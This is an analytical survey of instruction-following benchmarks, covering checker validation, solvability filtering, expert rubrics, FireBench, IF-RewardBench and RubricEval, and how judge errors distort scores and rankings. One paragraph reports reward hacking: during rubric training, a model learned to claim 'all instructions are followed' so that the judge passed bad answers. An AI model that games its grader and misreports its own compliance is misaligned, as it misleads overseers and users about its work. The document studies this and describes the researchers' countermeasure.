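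People can review the checker as well as the request. Anand and Chattaraj compared about 500 human labels with the verdicts of 19 checking programs. Eighteen of the programs agreed with the human labels every time, and the one for named sources agreed 80% of the time. They also found a bug in the check on title length. For the long coding tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), reviewers compare each instruction with its checker and confirm that every graded behaviour either is stated in the request or follows from a reference the model can consult.

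Dong and colleagues automated this comparison for IFEval++ by giving a model the checker's source code. Their method apparently flagged about a tenth of IFEval's original 541 prompts, and many of those were flawed or ambiguous, even though people had reviewed and edited every prompt by hand.

Dong and colleagues also argue that most of their items must be valid because GPT-5 passed all ten versions of 78.4% of them. This is good evidence that those items are valid, but it doesn't cover the other 21.6%, which would include any impossible items.

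Agreement among judges is useful mainly when it is unanimous. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four model judges with human labels. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. SEQUOR's filter discards constraints that its three judges often dispute, so it removes many unreliable ones and probably some that are fair but difficult.

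Agreement among the tested models can also reveal a faulty test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* treats it as a warning when several separately written programs agree with one another but not with the reference answer, though it notes that the models may share an error.

### Keeping only items that a strong model has solved

The most direct solvability filter keeps only items that a strong model solves at least once, as ComplexIF does within eight attempts. If the filter model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, the item survives with probability

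1 − (1 − p)⁸

Suppose a filter removes faulty items by keeping only those that a model solves at least once in eight independent attempts. An item that the model solves 30% of the time has a 94% chance of being kept, but this falls to 34% for an item solved 5% of the time and 8% for one solved 1% of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the hardest valid items along with the impossible ones. The resulting benchmark can show that other models are worse than the one used for filtering, but it has few items that could show they are better.

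The same arithmetic applies to marking errors. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of answers to an impossible item, that item also has a 34% chance of surviving the filter. The filter is much safer with an accurate checking program than with a judge.

Keeping only the items that one model can solve can also favour that model. Suppose two equally able models can each solve 60 of 100 candidate items, with 40 in common. If the builder keeps only the 60 that the first model can solve, the first model scores 100% on the finished test and the second scores 67%. The real advantage is usually smaller, because models solve many items only some of the time, so the first model may fail items in the test that it solved during filtering.

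Being a filter model did not give a decisive advantage in ComplexIF. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the filter models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't, beat it by 17 points on the program-checked items. Opus led by about four points on the rubric items, which it had also written. That lead could come from having written the items or from a real difference in skill. A builder can reduce the problem by accepting an item if any of several models from different developers solves it, or if a person has written an answer that passes.

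Annotators for AdvancedIF (He et al.) kept only prompts on which a model failed, which makes the test harder but also raises the share of any faulty prompts. If 3% of the draft prompts are impossible and the model fails 30% of the valid ones, impossible prompts make up about 9% of those kept. AdvancedIF relies on several rounds of human review to remove them.

### Programs or expert rubrics

Surge AI (2025), a company that sells expert-written data and helped build AdvancedIF, argues against program-checked constraints. Its IFEval-style example asks for a research proposal on how language changes, with no commas and no letter "c". The proposal couldn't use the words "change", "lexical" or "communication", but could pass even if it drifted off topic to bird migration. Surge AI says such rules have almost no overlap with what people ask for, such as a professional tone or a meal plan that accounts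 for an allergy mentioned six messages earlier.

This is an overstatement, since people do ask for word limits and valid JSON. But a rubric item can check the meal plan, which no short program can do.

He and colleagues had experts write all 1,645 prompts in AdvancedIF and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. The same person wrote the prompt and its rubric, so that the criteria would match what the prompt meant, and other people then reviewed the rubric. There are three groups:

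| Group | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single requests | 402 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Rules in a system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

In the conversations, experts chatted with a model and then wrote the final request in response to what it had said. OpenAI's o3-mini judges only the last answer, which passes if it meets every criterion:

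| Model | Complex | Carried over | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick after rubric training | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

Rules in a system prompt may look hardest because those prompts have the most criteria. If failures are independent, GPT-5's scores imply that it meets about 98% of criteria on complex requests, 97% on system prompts and 95% on carried-over instructions, so following instructions from earlier turns may be harder than following a system prompt. Mercor's *AdvancedIF* leaderboard has since listed a top score of 86.7%.

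The last row of the table comes from a training method in which one model writes rubrics for new prompts and another judges the answers. An answer earns a reward only if it meets every criterion. The trained model gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF and improved from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, and its ArenaHard score didn't fall. On this evidence, rubric training avoids the damage to general quality that Pyatkin and colleagues saw after training on constraints alone. Surge AI concludes that rubrics work better than counting capital letters, but He and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on program-checked constraints.

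Giving partial credit for each criterion led to a lower average, 53.6. The reported average for a mixture of the two rewards is 55.7, which falls between the other two, but the mixture's three group scores average only 52.8, which would put it last. Each result comes from a single run, so the order of the two weaker methods would be uncertain even without this discrepancy.

Rubrics don't prevent cheating. Early in the work by He et al., the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to pass bad answers. The team responded by training a better judge and adding two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and one against unfinished answers.

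Even the example used to showcase the improved judge contains errors. The request is for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks, a first paragraph of around 50 words, and "dragon" in capitals everywhere except that paragraph. The model trained with the improved judge wrote ten exclamation marks and a 34-word first paragraph that includes "DRAGONS". A short program would have caught at least the extra exclamation marks.

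Expert rubrics are also expensive, so builders can afford fewer items. AdvancedIF has about 12,400 criteria. ComplexConstraints, a later set from Surge AI, has 1,559 criteria but only 75 prompts. With so few prompts, two models that each pass about half would have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Program-checked items from business use

FireBench weakens the claim that programs can check only artificial constraints. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *FIREBENCH*, start from what companies need when they build a model into their own software. If another program has to read the answer, a correct answer in the wrong format is useless. The 2,470 items cover six abilities:

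- **Format:** answering questions or writing code in a prescribed layout, such as JSON or XML.
- **Ordered questions:** collecting 10 to 15 details from a customer, one at a time and in a fixed order.
- **Ranking:** returning the top rows of a table, copied exactly.
- **Declining:** refusing to answer when the model is likely to be wrong or a document lacks the information.
- **Required content and forbidden content:** meeting extra demands on what a programming or writing answer includes or leaves out.

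Programs, or simple matching against a known answer, check the first four, and GPT-4.1 judges the two kinds of content rule. These are the results for four of the 11 models:

| Model | Format | Ordered | Ranking | Declining | Required | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.3 | 65.5 | 92.5 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 62.2 | 53.5 | 93.0 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
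| GPT-4.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 63.3 | 52.5 | 16.0 | 62.4 | 70.5 | 82.5 |

The best model depends on the task. GPT-4.1 leads on format but fails two thirds of the ranking items, where reasoning makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues give DeepSeek the best overall score, 74.0%, and report that no model passed 75%. However, they define the overall score as the average over categories, and DeepSeek's six category scores average 77.3%.

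GPT-4.1 is the judge for both kinds of content rule, and it also comes first or ties for first on both. This could reflect a bias towards its own answers, but it also leads on format and ordered questions, which programs check, and Kimi K2 Instruct matches its 94.5% on forbidden content. The results neither show nor rule out such a bias.

FireBench is less natural than its purpose suggests. Many of its questions come from academic tests, with business-style conditions attached. Some of its formats are deliberately odd. One uses a familiar command for boxing the final answer, but with square brackets instead of curly ones. GPT-4.1 always got the usual version right, but got the odd one right only 53% of the time. As with IFBench, a program can easily check whether a skill extends beyond familiar patterns.

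The ordered questions may have another fault, because the tested model plays both the support agent and the customer. If it volunteers extra details as the customer, it may perform worse as the agent.

### Which answers judges mark worst

Two benchmarks from 2026 test the judges themselves. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected about 24,600 instructions, filtered them for quality and difficulty, and removed unclear or impossible ones by hand. They had one of 16 models write eight answers to each remaining instruction. Two people judged whether each answer met each constraint, except for constraints that already had a checking program, and an inspector resolved disagreements.

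One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Annotators reviewed these comparisons and kept the 71.2% they all accepted, which left 842 instructions, 6,011 answers and 9,145 comparisons.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many cases a judge finds with how many of its findings are right, and the rank correlation between the judge's order of the answers and the correct one:

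| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The answers met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 in the first column. The second column is more informative and shows that judges are much worse at noticing broken constraints. Even human judges who hadn't worked on the data reached only 0.744, so some verdicts are probably matters of opinion.

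Judges did worst, and fell furthest behind humans, on style and on situation, such as whether an answer suits the circumstances described. Chains of steps and conditional branches were harder to judge than flat constraints, and longer lists of constraints also made ranking less accurate. Answers from stronger models were harder to rank too, probably because they are better and more alike.

Pan and colleagues test single verdicts in RubricEval. They took human-written or human-checked rubrics from existing benchmarks and discarded every criterion on which four judges immediately agreed. The rest went through two more stages:

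1. The four judges reconsider each disputed criterion on its own and give reasons. If they now agree, it joins the easy set, which has 2,034 verdicts.
2. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read those reasons and decide independently. If they agree, the criterion joins the hard set, which has 1,452. Otherwise it is dropped.

On balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard set, and o3 came first with 84.8%. But o3 helped decide the hard set's labels, so its lead partly reflects agreement with its own judgments. People who labelled a sample of 160 verdicts from both sets agreed with 85.0% of the official labels, so some of the judges' apparent errors must be errors in the labels. Both sets also leave out straightforward cases, so a judge's ordinary error rate is lower than these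 figures suggest.

Most of the judges handled five criteria poorly: whether an answer stays on topic, follows a layout, meets a general standard of quality, completes the task, and keeps to a role. The layout result is surprising because Wen and colleagues found judges relatively good at checking format. RubricEval contains only disputed cases, so its layout criteria may be unusually tricky. When a program can check the layout, a benchmark builder has little reason to use a judge.

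How a benchmark builder uses a judge matters almost as much as which judge they choose. On a mixed RubricEval sample, GPT-4.1 reached 63.4% when it marked a whole checklist at once without giving reasons, and 82.2% when it marked one criterion at a time and explained each verdict. The second method requires far more calls, and AdvancedIF alone would need about 12,400 for each tested model. He et al. send the whole rubric in one call.

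### How far to trust scores and rankings

Pan and colleagues had three judges mark the same answers from Qwen 2.5 7B on CFBench, an existing instruction-following benchmark. When the judges marked a whole checklist at once without giving reasons, the score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they marked one criterion at a time and gave reasons, it still ranged from 62% to 74%. An absolute score on a judged benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the judge, and means little without the judge's name and method.

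Rankings hold up better, for a simple reason. Suppose a model meets a share p of the criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects a share a of those and wrongly accepts a share b of the rest. The reported score is:

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Let a be the share of met criteria that the judge marks as failed, and b the share of unmet criteria that it marks as met. If a and b are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a better model still gets a higher score, although the gap shrinks. With a = 5% and b = 30%, models that truly meet 90% and 85% of the criteria would score 88.5% and 85.3%. This fits the results in ComplexIF, where changing the judge moved the average score by several points but barely changed the models' ranking.

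The ranking can change when the judge makes different errors on different models. If the second model's violations are subtler and the judge accepts 60% of them, that model scores 89.8% and moves into first place. This is a real concern because Wen and colleagues found that stronger models' answers are harder to judge. The concern is greater when one of the models was trained against a similar judge, or is the judge.

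As with EIFBench, all-or-nothing scoring makes wrong rejections lower scores much more. Even on items with only eight criteria, a perfect model would score 66% if the judge independently rejected 5% of met criteria. AdvancedIF's top score of 86.7% suggests that its judge makes this error less often. If its errors are independent, it wrongly rejected at most about 2% of the criteria that the leading model met. The score doesn't limit how often the judge accepted unmet criteria, and judges are worst at noticing violations, so the leading model's true pass rate could well be lower than 86.7%.

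On AdvancedIF, GPT-5's 26-point lead over the original Llama 4 Maverick is far too large for plausible judging errors to reverse, but its three-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is small enough that they could. When He and colleagues checked their judge, o3-mini, it agreed with experts on 86.4% of individual criteria, so a modest difference in how it treats GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could account for the three-point lead. To test this, people would have to mark a sample of both models' answers and compare how often the judge wrongly passes each model.
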